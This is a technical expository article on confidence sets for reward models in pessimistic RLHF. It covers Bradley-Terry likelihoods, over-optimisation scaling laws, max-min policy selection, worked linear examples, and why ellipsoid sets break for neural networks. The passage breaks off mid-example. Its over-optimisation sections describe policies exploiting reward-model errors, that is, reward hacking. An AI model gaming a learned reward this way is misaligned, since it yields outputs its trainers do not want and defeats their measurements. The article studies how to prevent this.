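# Confidence sets for neural-network reward models in pessimistic preference learning

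## Learning a reward from comparisons, and acting cautiously on it

Preference learning methods train an AI system on people's choices between its outputs, rather than on a score specified in advance. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of chat assistants use to turn a raw language model into a helpful one. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such choices to give each response a score. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores. The literature calls the system being trained the policy and treats it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In robotics and games, people compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and the mathematics is much the same.

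A reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons is wrong about some responses, and a policy that maximises its scores shifts towards responses the model overrates. Pessimistic preference learning addresses this by forming a confidence set, the rewards that remain statistically plausible given the comparisons, and choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. When the reward is a linear function of known features, the set has a simple shape and the method has proven guarantees. But practitioners use neural networks, which make the set hard to describe and to search.

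### From choices to a reward

Most of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,a)$, and that people prefer $a^1$ to $a^2$ with probability

$$P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1) - r^*(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance.

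Let $\mathcal D$ be a dataset of comparisons, with $y=1$ where the person chose $a^1$ and $y=0$ where the person chose $a^2$. The log-likelihood of a candidate reward $r$, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write it, is

$$\ell_{\mathcal D}(r) = \sum_{(x,a^1,a^2,y)\in\mathcal D} \Big[\, y \log \sigma\big(r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2)\big) + (1-y)\log \sigma\big(r(x,a^2)-r(x,a^1)\big)\Big].$$

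The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat r$ is the reward in the chosen class that makes this sum largest. In language-model work, the class usually consists of language models with an extra output layer that returns a single number, and gradient descent finds the maximum approximately.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Both formulas use only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to $x$ leaves every probability unchanged. No amount of data can therefore determine $c(x)$. For a linear reward, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, adopt the convention that the parameters sum to zero. A convention does not help when the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, because the offset between the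 groups is then a real unknown. In the simplest case, where each response has its own parameter, the convention suffices only if a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses.

The missing constant affects how one can speak of a policy's value. Write $J(\pi; r)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$. The shift $c(x)$ moves $J$ by the same amount for all policies, since all of them face the same prompts, so a single value means nothing while a difference between two values does. The usual solution is to fix a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, most often the one that produced the data, and to work with

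$$V(\pi; r) = J(\pi; r) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}; r).$$

A two-response example in Zhu and Jordan's paper shows the harm in neglecting this. The responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first coordinate cancels in a comparison, so the data are informative only about the second coordinate's weight. Uncertainty about either response's score can then be arbitrarily large, while uncertainty about the gap between the two scores stays bounded. An algorithm that is cautious about individual scores would mark both responses down without limit, even with good evidence about which is better.

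### Over-optimisation

Developers use reward models in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty, where training maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in nats, how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective reweights the starting one, $\pi(a\mid x) \propto \pi_0(a\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,a)/\eta)$, so a small $\eta$ lets the reward dominate and a large $\eta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$.

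Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Its divergence from that policy is conventionally taken as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 6 nats for a thousand samples.

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, begins when further gains in the learned reward come with losses in the true one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model answers a prompt with $z_1$ or $z_2$, each with probability 0.49, or with $z_3$, with probability 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward gives weight 0.6 to quality and 0.4 to a spurious feature, which favours $z_3$ enough to give it the highest learned reward (a lead of more than 0.75 over $z_1$ on that feature is enough). This reward looks informative on ordinary outputs because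 it ranks $z_1$ above $z_2$ and $z_3$ is rare, but optimisation moves probability to $z_3$, the worst of the three. Even with a KL penalty, the reweighting formula implies that $z_3$ becomes more likely than $z_1$ once $\eta$ falls below roughly a third of the learned-reward gap between them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first to measure the effect systematically. Human labels were too expensive for a study this large, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score throughout. To make scores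 comparable, they shifted every reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, Gao and his co-authors found that the curves followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later damage, and both depend on the method and the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula the peak lies at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the best attainable gold score. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test, since the researchers chose it on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked it up to $n=60{,}000$. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them proxies of every size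 did little better than chance. The KL penalty was a disappointment: it acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence, though the result may depend on the training settings.

Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold reward, only by less than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that most of the decline comes from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within the data, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. If they are right, the harmful errors occur where comparisons are scarce, which an algorithm can try to detect. However, the gold model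 is a stand-in. It is a network of the same kind as the proxies and may share their errors. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula above fits the win rates that GPT-4 assigned to the outputs, and correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. The influence of policy size remains uncertain. Gao's group found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, and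 these two sizes are still the basis for the claim of weak dependence in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects results of this kind.

The most recent addition concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$. They prove that a policy with a divergence of at most $K$ nats, which draws on $M$ comparisons, cannot gain more than

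$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the starting policy, where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is simple: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws improves only with the square root of $\log N$. The divergence budget should accordingly grow with the logarithm of the data, and 500 times as many comparisons justify only about six more nats.

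Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99), although for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fit about as well. They selected and reweighted sampled responses, and have not yet tried human labels or policy training.

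### Pessimism as a rule

The case for pessimism starts from an account of where the loss comes from. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the learned reward $\hat r$, and let $\pi$ be any competitor. Without the KL terms, a decomposition that Xiong and colleagues use gives

$$J(\pi; r^*) - J(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\le\; \mathbb E_{\pi}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*].$$

The quantity $\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*-\hat r]$ is the amount by which the learned reward underestimates the competitor's expected reward. Standard statistics can bound this error because the competitor does not depend on the data. The overestimate for the chosen policy, $\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]$, is much harder to control, because the same data produced both $\hat r$ and $\hat\pi$, and optimisation favours policies whose reward $\hat r$ overestimates. If $\hat r$ were a lower bound on the true reward,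 this term could not be positive and could be dropped from the inequality.

Pessimism supplies such a bound at the level of whole policies. The algorithm builds a set $\mathcal R(\mathcal D)$ of rewards that are consistent with the comparisons, and then solves the max-min problem

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal R(\mathcal D)} \big[J(\pi; r) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}; r)\big].$$

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the rule in this general form, for any class of rewards. The core of the guarantee is short. The bracket is the relative value $V(\pi; r)$ from above. If the true reward belongs to the set, then for every competitor $\pi$

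$$V(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)} V(\hat\pi; r) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)} V(\pi; r).$$

The left inequality holds because $r^*$ is one of the candidate rewards, and the right one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value. If the competitor is the reference policy, the right-hand side is zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, however little data there is. The chosen policy falls short of a better competitor by at most the difference between that competitor's true value and its worst plausible value.

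A policy that simply maximises $\hat r$ has no comparable guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which this policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks, with high probability, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. More recently, *OPRIDE* (2026) combines a confidence set with pessimistic values to decide which further comparisons to request.

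In the three-response example, a hundred pairs sampled from the language model would include $z_3$ only about four times, so its plausible scores would range widely. Its worst-case score would be low, and the pessimistic policy would avoid it. This works only if the set contains a reward that rates $z_3$ low. If every network in the class relies on the same spurious feature, the worst case is as misleading as the best guess, which is why the theorems assume that the class contains the true reward. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that too little caution fails to prevent reward hacking and too much makes the algorithm discard good policies.

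### Coverage probability and data coverage

The literature uses "coverage" in two senses. One is coverage probability, which is a property of the procedure that builds the set $\mathcal R(\mathcal D)$ from a dataset $\mathcal D$. It is the share of sets that would contain the true reward if we repeated the procedure on many fresh datasets. The set is calibrated if this share matches the stated probability, usually written $1-\delta$.

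Data coverage is a property of a dataset in relation to a particular policy: how well the comparisons represent the responses which that policy produces. Zhan and colleagues measure the lack of it with a coefficient. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(a,a')$ be its error on the difference between two responses, $[r^*(a)-r^*(a')]-[r(a)-r(a')]$. Then, leaving the prompt out of the notation,

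$$C(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\ a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(a,a')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(a,a')\sim\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(a,a')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

A large $C(\pi)$ means that some reward in the class is nearly right on the data and badly wrong about $\pi$.

Suppose people have compared $z_1$ with $z_2$ ten thousand times but have never seen $z_3$. A sound procedure can still return a set that contains the true reward 95 per cent of the time, but the set allows a wide range of scores for $z_3$, so the guarantee for a policy that relies on $z_3$ is true but too weak to be useful. Many comparisons of all three responses would fix this, but an overconfident procedure could still make the set so small that it usually misses the true reward, and the guarantee doesn't apply when that happens.

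### Building the set and optimising over it

For a linear reward, the confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a formula gives its size. Zhu's group acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network, and they suggest heuristic substitutes, including the common penalty for departing from the original policy. Building an actual confidence set for a network requires deciding which of its many parameter settings count as plausible and how far from the best fit to go.

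Optimising over the set is a separate difficulty that would remain even if the set were perfect. The least favourable reward changes with the policy, and *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the reward and policy parameters as interdependent. Zhan's group call the max-min step computationally hard in general. In practice, the policy and the reward can be trained against each other, but Xu and colleagues warn that this is unstable because the policy has to improve under a reward that keeps changing.

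## The confidence set for a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues work out the case in which every step has a formula, and call their algorithm pessimistic maximum likelihood. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features,

$$r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a),$$

where $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing a response and $\theta$ is the list of weights that the method has to learn. In a language model, $\phi$ usually comes from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, so learning the reward means fitting only a new last layer. The analysis assumes that feature vectors have length at most $L$ and weight vectors length at most $B$, which keeps every reward between $-LB$ and $LB$.

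### From the estimate to an ellipsoid

Let $u_i = \phi(x_i,a_i^1)-\phi(x_i,a_i^2)$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. The Bradley-Terry probability is then $\sigma(\theta^\top u_i)$, so the model is logistic regression without an intercept. The log-likelihood is concave in $\theta$, so gradient ascent for the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum.

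How sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak shows how precisely the data determine each weight. Differentiating twice gives the information matrix

$$H = \sum_i w_i\, u_i u_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \sigma(\hat\theta^\top u_i)\big(1-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top u_i)\big).$$

The logistic weight $w_i$ is the variance of the comparison's outcome. It is largest, at 1/4, when the two responses are equally likely to win, and falls towards zero when one nearly always wins, because a nearly certain outcome carries little information about the size of the reward gap. If all the weights are equal, $H$ is proportional to the covariance matrix of feature differences, $\Sigma_{\mathcal D} = \frac1n\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$, which Zhu et al. use.

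With enough data the estimate is approximately normal around the true weights $\theta^*$, with covariance $H^{-1}$. The quantity $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ then follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and the set

$$\mathcal E = \big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H (\theta-\hat\theta) \le \rho^2\big\}$$

contains $\theta^*$ about 95 per cent of the time if $\rho^2$ is the 95th percentile of that distribution. This set is an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$, narrow in directions that many comparisons test and long in directions that few do. The radius $\rho$ is 2.45 for two features, about 11 for a hundred and about 64 for four thousand.

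Zhu's group do not rely on the normal approximation. Writing $\|e\|_A$ for $\sqrt{e^\top A e}$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest value the logistic weight can take, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible when the comparisons leave some direction untested. The proof does not specify the constant $C$, so the bound shows how fast the ellipsoid shrinks but doesn't give a numerical radius to use in a program.

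### The least favourable reward has a formula

For a policy $\pi$, let $u_\pi = \mathbb E_\pi[\phi(x,a)] - v$, where $v$ is the average feature vector of the reference policy. The estimated relative value of $\pi$ is $\hat\theta^\top u_\pi$, and its worst value over the ellipsoid is

$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal E}\theta^\top u_\pi \;=\; \hat\theta^\top u_\pi - \rho\,\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With $\theta = \hat\theta + e$, it gives $e^\top u_\pi \ge -\|e\|_H\,\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}$, and $\|e\|_H$ is at most $\rho$ inside the ellipsoid. The lower bound $-\rho\,\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}$ is attained at $e = -\rho H^{-1}u_\pi/\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}$. The formula omits the constraint $\|\theta\|\le B$ in Zhu's set. This can only lower the bound, so the bound remains valid.

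The penalty is therefore the radius times the length of the feature difference in the inverse-covariance norm. That length works much like the data-coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$. Xiong and colleagues explain that the length limits how much two candidate rewards can differ on a new pair, relative to how much they differ on the pairs in the dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two features and 104 comparisons. In 100 of them the responses differ by 1 in feature one only, and in the other 4 they differ by 1 in feature two only. Taking every logistic weight as 1/4, the information matrix is

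$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100/4 & 0\\ 0 & 4/4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the estimated weights are 0.5 for feature one and 0.8 for feature two. Three wins out of four would give feature two a weight of 1.1, which a little regularisation reduces to 0.8. The policy must choose between response A, which exceeds a reference response by 1 in feature one, and response B, which exceeds it by 1 in feature two.

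| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant comparisons | 100 | 4 |
| Estimated gain over the reference | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Length in the inverse-covariance norm | $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$ | $1/\sqrt{1}=1$ |
| Penalty (2.45 times the length) | 0.49 | 2.45 |
| Lower bound | 0.01 | −1.65 |

A greedy policy, which maximises the estimated reward, picks B, while the pessimistic policy picks A. The least favourable weights are $(0.01,\,0.8)$ for A and $(0.5,\,-1.65)$ for B, so the worst case depends on the policy even in this small problem. If B's estimate stayed at 0.8, the pessimistic policy would switch to B once B had 39 comparisons. If the true weights equal the estimates, the pessimistic choice earns 0.3 less reward than B.

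A's margin over the reference is fragile. The logistic weight at an estimated gap of 0.5 is 0.235, not 0.25, and this correction alone moves A's lower bound from 0.01 to −0.005. The ranking of A above B doesn't change. More seriously, four comparisons are far too few for the normal approximation. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a version that holds at finite sample sizes, provided that no comparison in the data is too long in the inverse norm. With the numbers above, this condition would require about 33 comparisons on feature two. The multiplier would then be about 7.9 instead of 2.45, even for a single direction fixed in advance, and A would need roughly 1,000 comparisons for a positive lower bound.

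Randomising can improve the lower bound slightly. A policy that chooses B 6 per cent of the time and A otherwise has a lower bound of 0.035, compared with 0.01 for A alone, because a single weight vector now has to be unfavourable to both responses. This gain disappears if the algorithm penalises each response separately and then averages, since no average of 0.01 and −1.65 can exceed 0.01. Xiong's group analyse both designs. Penalising the policy as a whole never gives a larger penalty than averaging the separate ones, and it keeps the guarantee that the result is no worse than the reference policy. Penalising each response gives up that guarantee, but it yields a corrected reward that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can use directly.

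### How the greedy choice fails

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with two options whose rewards are observed directly, with noise. The better option has a mean reward of 1 and $N-1$ observations, while the worse one has a mean of 0 and a single observation. As $N$ grows, the better option's average approaches 1, but the worse option's single observation, a normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, still exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time. When it does, the greedy rule picks the worse option, however large the dataset.

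The four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues has the same structure, with comparisons in place of observed rewards:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(1,1,0)$ | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | $(1,0,0)$ | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | $(0,0,0)$ | 0 |
| $a_4$ | $(0,1,0)$ | 0.1 |

The dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and only one of $a_2$ with $a_3$. With probability 0.27, $a_2$ wins the comparison with $a_3$, although $a_2$ is the worst response. The estimate then gives a positive weight to the first feature, whose true weight is −1. The other $n-1$ comparisons cannot correct this mistake, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same value of that feature, so it cancels. The greedy policy therefore chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 in reward relative to $a_4$. The proof uses lower bounds of 0.26 on the probability of the misleading win and 0.5 on the probability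 that the remaining data are typical, which gives an expected loss of at least 0.13.

The penalty that the pessimistic policy subtracts for the first feature does not shrink as $n$ grows, because only one comparison tests that feature. The advantage of $a_4$ over $a_3$ depends on the second feature, which the other $n-1$ comparisons test, so the penalty for that feature falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

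The theorem covers every $n>1$, but one step of the written proof assumes $n>500$. A simulation of the same problem gives some evidence for smaller $n$. As the number of comparisons grew from 10 to 500, with 100 repetitions at each size, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank while the greedy policy failed to improve. The estimation error in the covariance norm also went to zero. That norm gives a direction tested once in $n$ comparisons a weight of only $1/n$, so a large error in that direction adds little to the norm. A reward model can therefore predict new comparisons of the same kind very well and still lead the policy to a bad response.

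Both examples favour pessimism because the data cover the best option well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that the pessimistic rule in effect favours the option that appears most often in the dataset. If the best response were the one with a single comparison, the pessimistic policy would probably not choose it. Where the comparisons cover every direction well, the greedy policy also does well.

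The failure also requires a policy that can put all its probability on one response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the objective includes a KL penalty, acting on the plain estimate is efficient even if the data cover only the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty with weight $\eta$ keeps the probability of each response within a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$ of its starting value. That factor is 2.7 for $\eta=1$ but about 22,000 for $\eta=0.1$. The paper's bound for learning with fresh comparisons grows with the same exponential, so the guarantee is weak when the penalty is light.

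### How many comparisons the guarantee needs

Pessimism limits the shortfall against a competitor to the gap between its true and its worst plausible value. In the linear case both $\theta^*$ and the least favourable weights lie within $\rho$ of the centre of the ellipsoid, so for a competitor $\pi$ the shortfall is at most

$$2\rho\,\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}.$$

Only the competitor's features appear here. The data need not cover the many bad policies that the algorithm might have considered. Zhan and colleagues restate the result of Zhu's group as a sample size. To come within $\epsilon$ of the competitor, the method needs on the order of

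$$n \;\approx\; \frac{\|u_\pi\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}\; e^{4LB}\; d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to a constant. Halving the tolerated loss quadruples the data. Zhu and his co-authors also prove a lower bound of matching form: on the hardest problems with a given level of data coverage, no algorithm can improve on the dependence on coverage, $d$ and $n$ by more than a constant factor.

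The factor $e^{4LB}$ comes from $1/\gamma^2$. Two rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by up to $2LB$, and the logistic weight at that gap is $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. (The statement of the lemma has $LB$ in these exponents, but its proof requires $2LB$.) This makes $1/\gamma^2$ about 91 when $LB=1$, about 3,200 when $LB=2$ and about 164,000 when $LB=3$. In comparisons of whole trajectories, the rewards add up over the steps, so the exponent grows with trajectory length.

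Much of this extra width comes from the proof, which treats every comparison as the least informative one possible. The bound of Jun and colleagues uses the actual variance of each outcome instead, and its width has no separate exponential factor. However, they also show that when a learner picks comparisons to identify the best option, some problems require additional samples exponential in the size of the weights. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) removes the unfavourable dependence for general reward classes, again for a learner that chooses its own pairs. A fixed dataset allows no such choice. If it consists mostly of lopsided pairs, their low weights make $H$ small and the ellipsoid large, so the information matrix already accounts for them without a worst-case factor.

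All of these guarantees assume that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* analyzes ordinary RLHF, without pessimism, when this assumption fails. The bound then includes an error that is proportional to the mismatch between the true reward and its best linear approximation and does not shrink with more data. A confidence ellipsoid does not protect against this error either, because it keeps shrinking around the best linear fit as comparisons accumulate.

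### What made the calculation easy

The method depends on four properties of the linear problem.

- The features are fixed. An algorithm can compute the information matrix once, before policy training begins. Zhu's group point out that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, went on training the features while they fitted the reward. How to build a valid set around slowly changing features is a question they leave open.

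- The parameter is unique. With the sum-to-zero convention, and with comparisons that test every remaining direction, two different weight vectors always predict different choices on some pair in the data. Distance from $\hat\theta$ is then a meaningful measure of how far a reward departs from the best fit. In directions without data, the term $\lambda I$ keeps the ellipsoid bounded, at the price of a larger radius.

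- The set is convex. Any weighted average of two plausible weight vectors is also plausible, so the set is a single connected region with no separate pockets of plausible rewards for a search to miss.

- The inner minimum has a formula. The algorithm never has to search for the least favourable reward, and the max-min problem becomes a single maximisation. The quantity to maximise, $\hat\theta^\top u_\pi - \rho\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}$, is concave in the policy's probabilities, so every local maximum is a global one. Zhan and colleagues, who allow general reward classes, have no such formula.

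## Why that construction breaks for a neural network

The natural way to carry the ellipsoid over to a neural network is to treat the network as linear near its trained weights. Let $x$ now stand for a whole input, prompt and response together, and let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights. The gradient $g(x)$ of the reward at $\hat\theta$ has one entry per weight and measures how fast the reward of $x$ changes with that weight. For weights close to $\hat\theta$,

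$$r_\theta(x) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x) + (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top g(x).$$

The gradient replaces the fixed features $\phi$, and the rest of the construction carries over. The vector $u_i$ becomes the difference between two gradients, the information matrix is still $H=\sum_i w_i u_iu_i^\top$, and the uncertainty about a response is the length of its gradient in the $H^{-1}$ norm. This method is closely related to the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around the estimate with covariance $H^{-1}$.

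For a neural network, the parameter is no longer unique, the confidence set is no longer convex, the features change during training, and the inner minimum no longer has a closed form. In bad cases, the resulting penalty is smallest for responses that nobody has compared.

### Different weights, same reward

Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights,

$$r(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0),$$

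where $x$ is a single number describing a response, say how formal its tone is, with negative values for casual responses. If $b$ is positive and all the responses in the dataset have positive $x$, the reward is simply $abx$. Only the product $ab$ matters, so the weights $(1,1)$, $(4,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,4)$ all define the same reward.

Suppose people make 100 comparisons between responses at $x=1$ and $x=2$, and training ends at $a=b=1$. With every logistic weight taken as 1/4, as before, the information matrix is

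$$H = 25\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix} = 25\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so it has no inverse. With the radius of 2.45 for two parameters, the ellipsoid condition reduces to $|a+b-2|\le 0.49$, which describes an infinitely long straight strip. The weights that reproduce the estimated reward lie on the curve $ab=1$, which touches the middle of the strip at $(1,1)$ and then bends out of the strip.

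| Weights $(a,b)$ | Reward for positive $x$ | $\lvert a+b-2\rvert$ | In the strip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1)$ | $x$ | 0 | yes |
| $(4,\ 0.25)$ | $x$ | 2.25 | no |
| $(2,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0 | yes |

The strip excludes some parameters that give exactly the estimated reward. It also includes parameters that give zero reward everywhere, even though the product $ab$ has a standard error of 0.2 and zero is five standard errors from the estimate.

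Convexity fails in the same example. The average of $(4,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,4)$ is $(2.125,\,2.125)$, whose product is about 4.5 instead of 1. Averaging the weights of two plausible networks can therefore give an implausible one, and a search along the straight line between them may pass through implausible weights.

Larger networks have many more such symmetries. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) point out in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* that swapping the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units has $1{,}000!$ such orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Each ReLU unit can also be rescaled as in the example above. Sometimes a whole family of weights gives the same function. In the network $\gamma+\delta\,\sigma(\alpha+\beta x)$, for example, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have no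 effect when $\delta=0$. Chatterjee and Sudijono also cite a proof that two networks can be close as functions even when no weights that produce one are close to any that produce the other. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of how much two rewards differ.

### An information matrix without an inverse

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a statistical model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the information matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise. It shows that the information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) classes deep networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models as singular models, for which the Laplace approximation is invalid. Murfet and colleagues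 tried the approximation on the final layers of small regression networks with three inputs, and its prediction error was at least ten times that of the other methods they tested.

A cruder problem is that reward models have more weights than comparisons. Each comparison adds a matrix of rank one to $H$, so the rank of $H$ cannot exceed the number of comparisons. The smallest proxy in the over-optimisation study by Gao and colleagues had 3 million parameters and 100,000 comparisons, which leaves at least 2.9 million directions in weight space untested. At this size, the chi-square rule also gives an absurdly large radius, $\rho\approx 1{,}730$, so even a well-tested response would be penalised by 1,730 standard errors.

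Counting every weight overstates the model's freedom. The two-weight example has one effective parameter, the product $ab$. Murfet and colleagues define an effective number of parameters for singular models, based on how fast the volume of nearly correct weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. When the model class contains the true function, this number is at most the actual number of weights and can be far smaller. However, it depends on the true function, which is unknown, so it does not directly give a radius for the confidence set.

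Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a bound on the error in the weights of a nonlinear reward. They note that the earlier nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues contains terms, proportional to the curvature of the reward in its weights, that remain even with infinite data. Their own bound shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ weights and $n$ comparisons. But it requires the gradient covariance

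$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}(\theta^*) = \frac1n\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$$

at the true weights to have a strictly positive smallest eigenvalue. In the two-weight example this eigenvalue is zero, and it is zero for any network with more weights than comparisons.

### A response that nobody has compared

The usual remedy for a singular matrix is the ridge term from the linear case, which replaces $H$ by $H+\lambda I$. This gives each untested direction a variance of $1/\lambda$, as if the developer had placed a normal prior with that variance on each weight. In the two-weight example with $\lambda=1$, it gives the correct standard error of 0.2 for the reward at $x=1$ relative to a reference response at $x=0$, because the uncertainty about the individual values of $a$ and $b$ cancels in the reward.

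Now add a unit that responds only to casual responses:

$$r(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx) + p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-qx),$$

with $q$ positive. Every comparison still involves positive $x$, where the new unit outputs zero, so the comparisons exert no pull on $p$ or $q$. Regularised training shrinks such idle weights towards zero. Suppose it stops at $p=q=0.01$.

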